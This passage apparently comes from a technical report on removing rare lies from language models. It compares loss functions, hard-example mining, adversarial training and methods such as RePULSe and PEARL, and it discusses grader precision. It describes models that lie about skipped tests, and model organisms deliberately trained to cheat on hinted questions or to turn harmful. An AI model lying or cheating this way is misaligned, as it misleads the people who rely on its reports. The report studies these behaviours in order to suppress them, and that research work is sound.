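A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. Networks trained with cross-entropy are often overconfident, partly because the loss keeps rewarding higher confidence on examples they already classify correctly. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, showed that focal loss counteracts this. They proved that it is never smaller than

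$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{prediction}) - \gamma\, H(\text{prediction})$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the prediction spreads its probability. Minimising focal loss thus tends to keep some probability on other answers. The effect also shows up in the gradient, which falls below that of cross-entropy once the network is moderately confident in the correct answer.

They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ reduced this error from 17.5% to 5.1%, while the share of wrong labels hardly changed (23.3% to 22.8%). The results on text were less consistent. On a dataset of film-review sentences, the calibration error rose from 7.4% to 16.1%, even though the network mislabelled slightly fewer sentences. The best correction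 after training was to double all of the network's scores, which means it had been underconfident.

Underconfidence doesn't necessarily change a classifier's labels, but it matters for a model that samples its answers. Suppose a model starts with a 10% lie rate and trains on honest answers for 1,000 units. In the one-prompt model, cross-entropy lowers the rate to 0.099%, while focal loss lowers it only to 4.8%. The most likely answer is honest in both cases, but sampled answers would contain about 48 times as many lies after training with focal loss.

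Longer training would eventually remove this difference on clear prompts. As Mukhoti and colleagues note, when every example has a single correct label, full confidence in that label still minimises focal loss. But *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that when the evidence is unclear, the prediction that minimises focal loss can be higher or lower than the true probability for any $\gamma > 0$.

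The error can be large. In the previous section's example of a truncated test log, the check had been skipped in 1% of cases. Unweighted cross-entropy teaches the model to answer "skipped" 1% of the time. Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is minimized at about 15%, the same rate that cross-entropy would give with a weight of about 18 on the skipped cases. Focal loss can therefore cause false confessions even though nobody has put extra weight on confessing.

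*Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023) tries to correct the underconfidence with a loss that also uses the score of a competing class and encourages a larger gap between that score and the correct class's score. In an honesty setting, the competing class would be the lie, but a language model has no separate score for it.

Lowering the sampling temperature is simpler, and has the same effect as multiplying all of a model's scores. In the one-prompt model, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of lying. This reduces a lie rate of 4.8% to 0.25% but raises one of 90% to 98.8%, so it would make model B lie less often and model A more often. The result is only approximate for a real language model, which applies the temperature to each token separately.

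### Preference pairs and the starting point of DPO

Two groups have carried the focal idea over to preference training, and they chose opposite directions. Both started from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains on stored pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It gives each answer an implicit reward

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

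where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually its starting version, and $\beta$ is a setting. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was. From the two rewards DPO computes

$$s = \sigma\bigl(r(y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(y_{\text{rejected}})\bigr)$$

which is the model's implied probability that the preferred answer is better. The loss is $-\log s$. If $s$ is below 0.5, the model ranks the pair wrongly, and DPO pushes hardest on the pairs with the lowest $s$.

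To use DPO for honesty, a trainer would pair an honest answer with a lie and mark the lie as rejected. At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both rewards are zero and $s$ is 0.5 for every pair, whether the model tells the lie 90% of the time or once in 10,000 answers. DPO's first push therefore does not depend on how rare the lie is, unlike the push from supervised fine-tuning or policy gradient. As with direct suppression, though, the trainer must already have an example of the lie.

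"Hard" therefore means something different in DPO. In ordinary focal loss, an example is hard if the model gives the correct answer a low probability, whereas in DPO a pair is hard if training has so far moved the model towards the rejected answer, or not far enough away from it. A focal factor on $s$ can't separate a context like model A's, where lying is usual, from model B's ordinary prompts.

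### FocalPO

In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reverse the focal factor, multiplying DPO's loss by $s^\gamma$ instead of $(1-s)^\gamma$ to reduce the weight of misranked pairs. Their main reason is a finding by Chen and colleagues (2024) that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs even though its gradient emphasises them. They also observe that SimPO, a successful variant of DPO, adds a fixed margin to the loss, which reduces this emphasis as a side effect. Mislabelled pairs also tend to be misranked, which is another reason to be careful with misranked pairs.

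The experiments compared FocalPO with DPO by fine-tuning Llama-3-Instruct (8 billion parameters) and Mistral-Base (7 billion). AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answer to a reference answer on 805 instructions. Llama's win rate was 49.8% with FocalPO and 47.5% with DPO, or 54.7% and 48.2% after correction for answer length. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the rates were 34.6% and 33.1%. With Mistral, FocalPO's lead over DPO was 0.7 to 1.9 points on the same three measures. Llama's uncorrected AlpacaEval gain is only about 19 instructions, and the reported scores have no error bars, so the length-corrected result is stronger evidence.

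FocalPO's change to DPO is small. At their setting of $\gamma = 0.05$, the formula for its gradient gives a push of

$$(1-s)\,s^\gamma\,(1 + \gamma \log s)$$

compared with DPO's $1-s$, leaving out the factor of $\beta$ common to both. For a badly misranked pair with $s = 0.1$, that is 0.71 instead of 0.90. For a well-ranked pair with $s = 0.9$, it is 0.099 instead of 0.100. FocalPO thus favours correctly ranked pairs only by comparison with DPO, and it still pushes about seven times harder on the misranked pair.

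Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried the original direction, which stresses misranked pairs, and it did worse than DPO. However, they tested it with $\gamma = 1$, which cuts the push on a pair with $s = 0.9$ by about 80%. Their own version used $\gamma = 0.05$, which cuts the push on a pair with $s = 0.1$ by only about 20%. The poor result could therefore come from the strength of the change as much as from its direction.

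### LifeAlign

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, kept the original direction because they were working on a different problem. They trained models on six preference datasets in sequence, which can make a model forget earlier preferences as it learns later ones. In their view, part of the damage comes from continued pressure on pairs that the model has already learned. Their loss is

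$$-(1-s)^2 \log s$$

so a pair's influence fades as the model becomes more confident in the correct ranking. They also replay some earlier data and use a second component that filters each dataset's parameter changes before merging them into the model.

Li, Zhou and colleagues say the factor $(1-s)^2$ is close to 1 for new or poorly learned pairs, but new pairs start at $s = 0.5$, where the factor is 0.25. The push on such a pair is 0.30, compared with 0.50 under DPO.

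They tested each component separately on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With neither, the average score from an automatic judge after the last dataset was 49.11. The focal loss alone raised it to 51.83, the filtering component alone to 55.63, and both together to 57.42. The average drop in performance on earlier datasets shrank from 7.02 points to 4.47 with the focal loss alone. The focal loss seems to help, but filtering raised the score more.

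### What the two methods imply for lies

The one-prompt model allows a direct comparison. Suppose a trainer has one stored pair, an honest answer and a lie, the model starts with a lie rate of 1%, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows the units of training needed for each cut in the lie rate. These figures are again derived.

| Fall in lie rate | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | FocalPO | LifeAlign's loss |
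|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 902 | 49 | 52 | 91 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 9,002 | 56 | 59 | 130 |

All three preference losses remove the lie far faster than supervised fine-tuning, because their push depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, not on how rare the lie has become. FocalPO is nearly identical to DPO here. LifeAlign's loss is slower than the other two, and the gap widens, but its push fades early, which could protect the model's other behaviour when the lie shares parameters with true statements.

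These figures hold only if the stored lie stands for all the lies the model would tell.

Neither paper measures dishonesty. Both use TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that the Llama model scored 59.7 with FocalPO and 56.3 with DPO, but a higher score can reflect fewer errors rather than fewer lies. In LifeAlign, TruthfulQA is the last of the six training datasets, so it serves as one more set of preferences to learn. The win rates and judge scores are even less direct measures of honesty, since a confident lie about a skipped check could please a judge who sees only the answer.

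So the two studies give no reason to prefer either direction for removing lies. A fair test would be to train the same model with DPO and with each variant, using the same pairs of honest and dishonest answers and matched strengths, and then count the lies in many sampled answers to each prompt. This would first require pairs whose rejected answers are lies that the model itself tells.

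## Hard-example mining

Preference training can suppress a lie quickly, but only after someone has found it. Hard-example mining is the classical way to collect a model's mistakes and train on them.

### Mining in object detection

Hard-example mining matured in object detection, where most candidate regions are easy to classify. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) traces it to an older practice called bootstrapping or hard negative mining, which most successful detectors of the time relied on. The trainer froze the detector, ran it over the images and collected the background regions it misclassified as objects. The trainer then trained the detector on this collection and repeated the process.

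Alternating between training and searching for hard examples is slow for a neural network that learns from a small batch of images at every step, so the online version searches within each step. The network computes a loss for every candidate region in the batch, the training program sorts the regions by loss, and only those with the highest loss contribute to the update. The 2016 method looks for hard examples of every class, not only background, so "example" replaced "negative" in the name.

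Online mining drops easy regions altogether, whereas focal loss only shrinks their contribution. In the earlier image with 100,000 easy background regions and 100 hard objects, keeping the 100 regions with the highest loss would mean training on the objects alone. Both methods also emphasise mislabelled regions, because a network that classifies such a region correctly has a high loss on it.

The search for hard examples takes little work because the regions are already in the image and labeled, and one pass of the network is enough to rank them.

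### Prioritized replay

Many reinforcement learning agents keep a memory of past experience, the replay buffer, and train on samples from it. Each entry, or transition, records a state, the agent's action, the reward and the state that followed. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a way to replay the most surprising transitions more often. Its measure of surprise is the temporal-difference (TD) error

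$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $V(s)$ is the agent's estimate of future reward from state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. A large error means that the outcome was far from the agent's estimate.

A new transition enters the buffer with the highest priority, so that the agent replays everything at least once. After each replay, the agent updates its estimates and stores the transition's new TD error. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns language models, gives the usual sampling rule as

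$$P(i) = \frac{m_i^\alpha}{\sum_k m_k^\alpha}, \qquad m_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

Here $m_i$ is the priority of transition $i$, the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps it above zero, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly sampling favors high priorities. At $\alpha = 0$ every transition is equally likely. Because this rule over-represents surprising transitions, each transition also gets an importance weight of $(1/(N P(i)))^\beta$, divided by the largest such weight, where $N$ is the size of the buffer. The exponent $\beta$ rises to 1 during training.

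As a worked example, suppose a buffer holds one lie with priority 1 and 999 honest answers with priority 0.01. Uniform sampling would replay the lie 0.1% of the time, while the rule with $\alpha = 1$ replays it 9.1% of the time. But at $\beta = 1$ the lie's weight is a hundredth of an honest answer's, so on average it contributes no more than any other answer, and prioritized replay mostly changes the noise in the updates. A trainer who wants the lie to count for more has to leave the correction incomplete by setting $\beta$ below 1.

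*Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) notes that a transition's stored priority is only its error from the last time the agent sampled it, and that greedy sampling combined with noisy value estimates increases variance. Stored lies can also become outdated. Suppose the model told a lie when its lie rate was 1%, and the rate has since fallen to 0.01%. If the trainer corrects for this change, the stored lie gets a hundredth of its original weight, so the push against lying shrinks along with the lie rate, as it does under ordinary policy gradient. Without the correction, replaying the lie is a form of direct suppression.

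### What a rare lie costs to find

Both methods choose among examples that the trainer already has. The photograph already contains every hard region, and the replay buffer stores the agent's past experience. A lie that the model tells with probability $p$ must first be sampled, which takes $1/p$ answers on average, or 100,000 at a lie rate of 0.001%.

How much mining helps depends on why the lie is rare. The table gives calculated averages for what Gupta and colleagues' search would find in models A and B with 64 answers to each of 5,000 prompts.

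| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies found | 288 | 288 |
| Prompts with at least one lie | 5 | 280 |
| Lies expected in 64 new answers to one of those prompts | 58 | 0.06 |

With model A, the search finds five prompts that reliably produce lies, and every further answer to them is useful. With model B, it finds 280 prompts that each produced a lie by chance. Model B is no more likely to lie on these prompts than on any others, so training on them as "hard" prompts would gain nothing. The 288 lies are still useful, but the trainer found them by brute force.

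Model A thus calls for a search for prompts, and model B for a search for answers.

### Searching for prompts

Adversarial training adds the prompts that red-teaming finds to the training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any continuation in which a character seemed to be injured. The system failed only if the classifier let through a continuation in which a character was injured.

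Ziegler and colleagues trained their first classifier on 166,210 story snippets labeled by human contractors, then searched for its mistakes in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand, adding 1,492 to the training data. In the second, a language model paraphrased the snippets they had found, adding 12,514. In the third, contractors worked with a software assistant and added 4,904. Each time, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary snippets to keep the training set the same size.

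The search made further failures harder to find. Contractors using the assistant needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes to find one in the last. Without the assistant, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The later failures also seemed milder, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

The search made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Of 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 were injurious, and the four successive classifiers missed 2, 3, 2 and 2 of them. The first classifier already missed so few that the test could not have shown an improvement.

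Much of this reliability came from a strict threshold. The classifiers rejected any continuation that scored above about 0.2%, which also threw out about a quarter of the harmless ones. Raters hardly noticed, preferring the filtered story about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Ziegler and colleagues caution that thresholds this strict may not work for open-ended tasks. Honesty looks like a hard case. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, but a question about whether the tests passed often has only one true answer, so a filter that blocked a quarter of true reports would do real damage.

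The study also shows that mining can collect examples with doubtful labels. Contractors were told to submit injurious snippets, but when other contractors labelled the handwritten snippets from the first round, they judged only 46% of the training set to be injurious. Against the stronger classifiers, contractors tended to submit borderline cases. The researchers searched in a different way and could still find clearer failures, so the time needed to find a failure depends partly on who is searching.

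More recent work automates the search. Gupta and colleagues, for example, used automatic judges instead of human labellers. Either study could be adapted to honesty for model A, where searchers could look for situations in which the assistant has something to hide. This would not help with model B, because no prompt is a better place to look than any other.

### Searching for answers

Zhao and colleagues take the prompt as given and search for bad answers to it. Their method, RePULSe, first defines a target distribution, which favours answers with low reward:

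$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the main model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the target favours bad answers. Because the formula includes $\pi$, the target concentrates on bad answers that the main model might give.

Sampling from the target directly is impractical, so a proposal model $q$ learns to imitate it. At each training step, the proposal model writes several answers to the prompt. Each answer gets an importance weight

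$$w(y) \propto \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}}{q(y \mid x)}$$

and the weights sum to one. They correct for the difference between what the proposal model writes and what the target contains. If the proposal model writes two lies equally often, but the main model is nine times as likely to tell the first, the first gets nine times the weight.

A second loss lowers the log-probability of the weighted answers in the main model, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the main model's own answers. The proposal model trains on the same weighted answers, with an objective that penalises it for missing parts of the target, so that it produces as many different kinds of bad answer as possible.

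For the second loss, Zhao and colleagues first tried policy gradient on the bad answers, with the average reward of those answers as the baseline. The least bad answers scored above the average and became more likely, so the main model soon learned to give answers that were bad but not the worst. In honesty training, the least bad answer among a set of lies could easily be a half-truth. The final version instead lowers the probability of all the weighted answers.

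In the one-prompt model, with a reward of 1 for honesty and 0 for a lie, the second loss pushes $z$ down with strength $\alpha(s - p)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the loss, $p$ is the lie rate and $s$ is the share of lies in the target. The table gives derived values for $\beta = 10$, assuming the proposal model samples the target accurately.

| Lie rate | Lies in the target | Push from the second loss, divided by $\alpha$ | Push from policy gradient |
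|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1% | 95.7% | 0.96 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01% | 68.8% | 0.69 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001% | 18.1% | 0.18 | 0.00001 |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 0.02 | 0.000001 |

The push to lower the lie rate stays strong until the rate approaches $e^{-\beta}$, here about 0.005%, and then fades. So $\beta$ sets a rough stopping point, which direct suppression of a stored lie lacks.

### How RePULSe performed

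Zhao and colleagues tested the idea by training DistilGPT2, a very small language model, on a single prompt with answers of at most two tokens. An answer was bad if it contained a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. With answers this short, they could calculate the exact probability of a bad one. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then barely at all, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level. All methods earned nearly the same average reward, so this difference could not be detected from average reward alone.

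They then trained two larger models on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke bad answers. SmolLM-135M-Instruct wrote answers of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote answers of up to 100. An answer counted as bad if a reward model gave it an extremely low score.

RePULSe needs answers from both the proposal model and the main model at each step, which roughly doubles the computation. For a fair comparison, every method got the same total number of sampled answers, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still achieved a better trade-off between average return (reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model) and bad answers on both models, with the clearest gains where bad answers were already rare.

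The test on the larger model used five training runs, each evaluated on 10,000 answers (four for each of 2,500 new prompts). A run with a bad-answer rate of 0.01% would produce about one bad answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about rates that low. RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack, but that test covered only ten prompts.

Zhao and colleagues describe two limits of RePULSe that matter for honesty. Halving the number of updates does little harm only if the main model has nearly finished learning. When they weakened the penalty for drifting, which lengthens training, RePULSe beat ordinary reinforcement learning after the same number of passes through the prompts but fell far behind versions that had trained for twice as many. They also expect the proposal model to struggle when the original model is already good, as Model B is, because rare failures give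 it little to learn from. A trainer would also have to guard the proposal model, since it is trained to misbehave.

The grader's errors also limit the method. Suppose model B's lie rate has fallen to 0.01%, and the grader wrongly labels one honest answer in 1,000 as a lie. Mislabelled honest answers would outnumber lies ten to one. A target built from the grader's labels would consist mostly of honest answers, and the second loss would push the model away from them.

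### Can any method find rare answers cheaply?

A good proposal model has to produce the lies that the main model would tell. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measures how well existing methods do this for rare behaviours in general. The task is to sample from the posterior, which is the distribution of a model's own answers to a fixed prompt, restricted to answers that show a chosen behaviour. The simplest method is to draw ordinary answers and discard those without the behaviour. This is perfectly accurate but takes an average of $1/p$ answers per hit, where $p$ is the probability that an answer shows the behaviour.

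To get reference probabilities, Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million answers to each of 20 user prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. They searched the answers for seven behaviours that a text pattern can detect, such as a swear word, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about 0.00001 to 0.1.

A method passes a task if its sampler shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its answers and uses at most twice as much compute per answer as the original model. For the rarest tasks, this means making the behaviour about 10,000 times more likely. The score measures how far the sampler's hits are from the true posterior, using the KL divergence in both directions. One direction penalises samplers that miss typical answers, and the other penalises those that produce answers the model would hardly ever give.

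No method both used little compute and was faithful. Using system prompts to ask for the behaviour, or steering the model's internal activations towards it, takes little compute, but these methods stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences (roughly, generated or scored answers). Fine-tuning the model on true posterior samples kept improving and caught up with them after about a million inferences, when the typical training set contained about 300 hits.

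Specialised training methods from earlier papers did no better than this simple fine-tuning with the same amount of compute. At about half a million inferences, most of their failed runs were on behaviours with a probability below 0.0001, where they found few hits to learn from.

One of these methods, contrastive twist learning, belongs to the same family as the loss that trains RePULSe's proposal model, so the result is a warning for RePULSe, though not a direct test of it. Xun and colleagues gave each method only yes-or-no labels, which provide no signal until a hit appears, while RePULSe's reward also separates slightly bad answers from very bad ones. Xun and colleagues also built a separate sampler for every task, while Zhao and colleagues trained one proposal model on 20,000 prompts and could spread the training compute across them. An honesty grader that gives partial credit for half-truths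 would provide more guidance than one that only labels answers "lie" or "not a lie".

The low-compute methods can produce very unnatural samples. On one profanity task, the best of the selected system prompts had a KL divergence of about 25 in both directions, so its typical swearing answer was tens of billions of times more probable under the sampler than under the true posterior. For the fine-tuned sampler, the factor was about 70. Similarly, instructing a model to lie would give a trainer plenty of lies with little compute, but perhaps few that the model would tell on its own.

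Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours that need a language model as judge. One is false claims of physical embodiment, where the model describes a body or personal history it does not have. This is probably the closest thing to a lie in their data, though a small model might make such claims by imitation, with no evidence against them in its context. Asked an ordinary question about how to excel in life without genetic gifts, the model made such a claim in 0.086% of its answers, almost exactly model B's rate. Every method did worse on these two behaviours than on the main benchmark, partly because the answers were much longer, and fine-tuning on true samples was not yet effective within the budget.

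### Restarting from half-finished misbehaviour

A trainer who already has some bad answers can use them as starting points. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PEARL, or Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. The method first samples and stores bad answers from the misbehaving model. During training, it cuts a stored answer off at a random point and has the current model continue from there. A grader scores only the continuation, and the update changes only the continuation's probability. GRPO compares several continuations of the same beginning, and answers written from scratch still count as usual.

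The aim is to teach the model to recover after it has begun to misbehave. Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely trains this skill, because a mostly well-behaved model seldom starts to misbehave.

A derived example shows why restarts could help with rare lies. Suppose model B begins a false claim in 0.1% of its answers and carries it through 90% of the time, which gives its lie rate of 0.09%. Ordinary sampling reaches the second step once in 1,000 answers, but a restart reaches it every time. In the one-prompt model, policy gradient with restarts needs about 120 units of training to cut the chance of carrying through the lie from 90% to 1%, which alone lowers the overall lie rate to 0.001%. Without restarts, the same reduction takes about 99,000 units.

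This only works if the model can still correct itself after it starts to lie. An assistant that starts to say the tests passed can correct itself in the next sentence, but one that falsely answers "yes" has completed the lie in one word.

He et al. tested PEARL on model organisms, meaning models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. One learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints in the prompt that pointed to a wrong option. In the sample training answer, the reasoning supports the correct option but ends with the hinted one, which fits this report's definition of dishonesty unusually well.

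The exploit rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without the hint but answers with the planted wrong answer when the hint is present. The table shows this rate and the accuracy without hints for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B. Supervised fine-tuning used 1,000 hinted questions with honest reasoning and correct answers.

| | GPT-OSS-20B, exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, exploit rate | Qwen3-4B, accuracy |
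|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| After learning to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| GRPO after brief fine-tuning | 7.2% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

PEARL had the lowest exploit rate on GPT-OSS-20B and the highest accuracy after suppression on both models. On Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent, which directly suppresses the cheating answers, had an exploit rate of 0.6%, lower than PEARL's, but the model answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly. It still got 39.5% right without hints, so the damage was mostly confined to prompts with a hint. A low exploit rate therefore means little without the accuracy on those prompts.

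Plain GRPO failed completely on Qwen3-4B. The cheating model answered only 9.7% of hinted questions correctly, and GRPO compared answers in groups of four. If each answer were independently correct at that rate, about two thirds of the groups would contain no correct answer to reinforce. That would explain why the cheating persisted, but not why accuracy without hints fell to 25.1%. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO, which provides some honest answers to compare, prevented the collapse but still reduced accuracy. This matches the one-prompt model's behaviour at high lie rates.

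In PEARL, He and colleagues had a problem similar to the one Zhao and colleagues had with policy gradient on bad answers. When most continuations in a group cheat, an answer that is wrong but isn't the planted one can score above average. They therefore discard these answers so that GRPO doesn't reward the model for guessing.

### Does the correction last?

He and colleagues then continued training the corrected models to see whether the cheating came back. After 2,000 more examples of cheating, GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate was 21.8% with PEARL, 35.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 36.3% with GRPO. After 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning, which is closer to what developers do to their models, the rates were 4.1%, 11.1% and 12.4%, roughly double what they were before the extra training.

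On Qwen3-4B, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning both had an exploit rate of about 7.5% after 500 more examples of cheating, but after 2,000, supervised fine-tuning had the lower rate. He and colleagues attribute this to the easily recognisable hint, which lets supervised examples target the behaviour directly. Model A's skipped-check prompts are similarly easy to recognise. If a trainer can describe the context in which the model lies and write honest answers for it, restarts may not be worth the extra trouble.

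PEARL did best on a broader kind of misbehaviour. A second version of GPT-OSS-20B was trained on insecure code and, as earlier researchers had found with other models, became harmful in unrelated conversations. An automatic judge rated 29.5% of its answers as misaligned. After 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate was 14.8% with correction by supervised fine-tuning, 6.3% with GRPO and below 2% with PEARL.

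Some of that gain could come from PEARL's extra samples. When both methods sampled the same number of answers, 0.50% of GRPO's answers and 0.13% of PEARL's were misaligned before the additional training. Afterward, the rates were 1.5% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL. These later rates are better evidence for PEARL, because the test used 800 answers and the earlier rates amount to only four misaligned answers for GRPO and one for PEARL.

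These experiments all started with common misbehaviour, which He and colleagues had planted, so bad answers were easy to collect. At an exploit rate of around 70%, getting one stored answer takes fewer than two attempts on average, whereas collecting 1,000 lies from model B to use as starting points would take about 1.1 million graded answers. The cheating test had only 200 questions, and an exploit rate of 2% corresponds to about two of them, so the test could not measure rates as low as model B's starting rate. A proposal model like RePULSe's could in principle supply the stored lies, but neither group tried combining the two methods.

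## Detecting and counting rare dishonest answers

Every method described so far relies on a grader to detect lies. The grader is an ordinary classifier with a rare class, so findings on class imbalance apply to it more directly than to the model it helps to train. Trainers also need a grader to count the lies that remain after training. The worked examples below are derivations, not published results.

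### Most flagged answers are honest

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a grader catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are lies, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only 90 of the 1,089 flagged answers, about 8%, are lies.

The share of flagged answers that really are lies is the grader's precision:

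$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Here $p$ is the lie rate, $s$ is the share of lies that the grader catches, and $f$ is its false-alarm rate. The table gives the precision of a grader that catches 90% of lies.

| Lie rate | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

As training makes lies rarer, the grader's precision falls. Each time the lie rate falls tenfold, the grader's false-alarm rate must also fall tenfold to keep precision the same.

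On Model A's skipped-check prompts, 90% of answers are lies, so the same grader reaches a precision of 99.9%. A trainer who knows the context can grade only the answers to those prompts. Model B has no such context, but its trainer could send the 1,089 flagged answers through a second check. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, it would leave 81 lies and about 10 honest answers. A second run of the same grader would probably make the same mistakes, but a program that compares each answer with the test log might not.

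### What a hundredfold weight would teach

If the trainer gives flagged answers a weight of 100 in policy-gradient training, the wrongly flagged honest answers account for 48% of the total weight and the flagged lies for 4%.

False alarms do little damage if they fall on honest answers at random. In the one-prompt model at a lie rate of 0.1%, a flagged lie pushes $z$ down by 0.999, while a flagged honest answer pushes it up by only 0.001, because suppressing one honest answer mostly makes other honest answers more likely. The 90 flagged lies push $z$ down by about 90, and the 999 flagged honest answers push it up by about 1. The model still learns to lie less, though the weight also magnifies the noise.

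Systematic false alarms are much worse. Suppose they all fall on short, confident, true reports such as "All tests passed", which make up 2% of honest answers, and the grader flags half of these reports. Policy gradient then pushes down their score 11 times as hard as the score of the lie. The weight of 100 multiplies both pushes by about 99, so the ratio stays the same and the model mainly learns to stop giving these reports.

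Published tests of safety filters suggest that false alarms cluster by topic and dialect. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested filters that screen prompts for harmful content, using text from Taiwan. In its strict setting, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for image generators. One flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard American English but 44% of the same prompts rewritten in Chicano English. An honesty grader whose false alarms clustered this way would teach a model to avoid certain topics or styles.

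### Hard examples and mislabelled ones

Hard-example mining tends to pick out mislabelled examples along with the genuinely difficult ones. In 2022 Mindermann and colleagues proposed RHO-LOSS to separate the two. The method scores each example by

$$L_{\text{current}} - L_{\text{holdout}}$$

where $L_{\text{current}}$ is the loss of the model in training and $L_{\text{holdout}}$ is the loss of a second model that has trained only on other data. An example scores highly if the current model gets it wrong but the second model could predict its label. The table shows how this might work for a grader in training.

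| Example | Probability of its label, current model | Probability of its label, second model | Current loss | RHO-LOSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest answer | 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0 |
| Honest answer mislabelled as a lie | 2% | 2% | 3.9 | 0 |
| Unusual lie, correctly labelled | 10% | 80% | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Ranking by current loss would put the mislabelled answer first, while RHO-LOSS puts the unusual lie first.

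On Clothing-1M, a large set of web photographs with many wrong labels, Mindermann and colleagues reported that RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and reached 2% higher accuracy. Later evidence is mixed. In 2023 Kaddour and colleagues pretrained the language models BERT and T5 on a fixed compute budget and found that the gains from RHO-LOSS disappeared when they compared it with a baseline whose learning rate decayed fully within that budget. Rho-1, a 2024 successor, applies a similar comparison to single tokens and trains only on those where the model's loss most exceeds a reference model's.

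These results concern training speed and accuracy on ordinary data, and the comparison has two weaknesses with rare lies. If the second model's 10,000 training answers contain only ten lies, it may find every unusual lie unpredictable, and RHO-LOSS would then discard those lies along with the mislabelled answers. And if a flawed grader labelled both datasets, for example by marking short true reports as lies, the second model would learn to predict those wrong labels confidently, and RHO-LOSS would treat them as worth learning.

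A small set of labels checked by people would help with both detecting and counting dishonest answers. In the example of 100,000 answers, people could check all 1,089 flagged ones. The ten missed lies are much harder to find because they are scattered among 98,911 unflagged answers, so a reviewer would have to read almost 10,000 answers on average to find each one.

### Detectors trained on a few lies

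A developer may have only a handful of confirmed lies to build a detector from. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how well probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its text, work with so few examples. For their honesty tests, they used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the MASK benchmark, in which a model first answers neutral questions that establish what it believes and is then pressured to say something else. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure, so a wrong answer under pressure was a lie and not an error.

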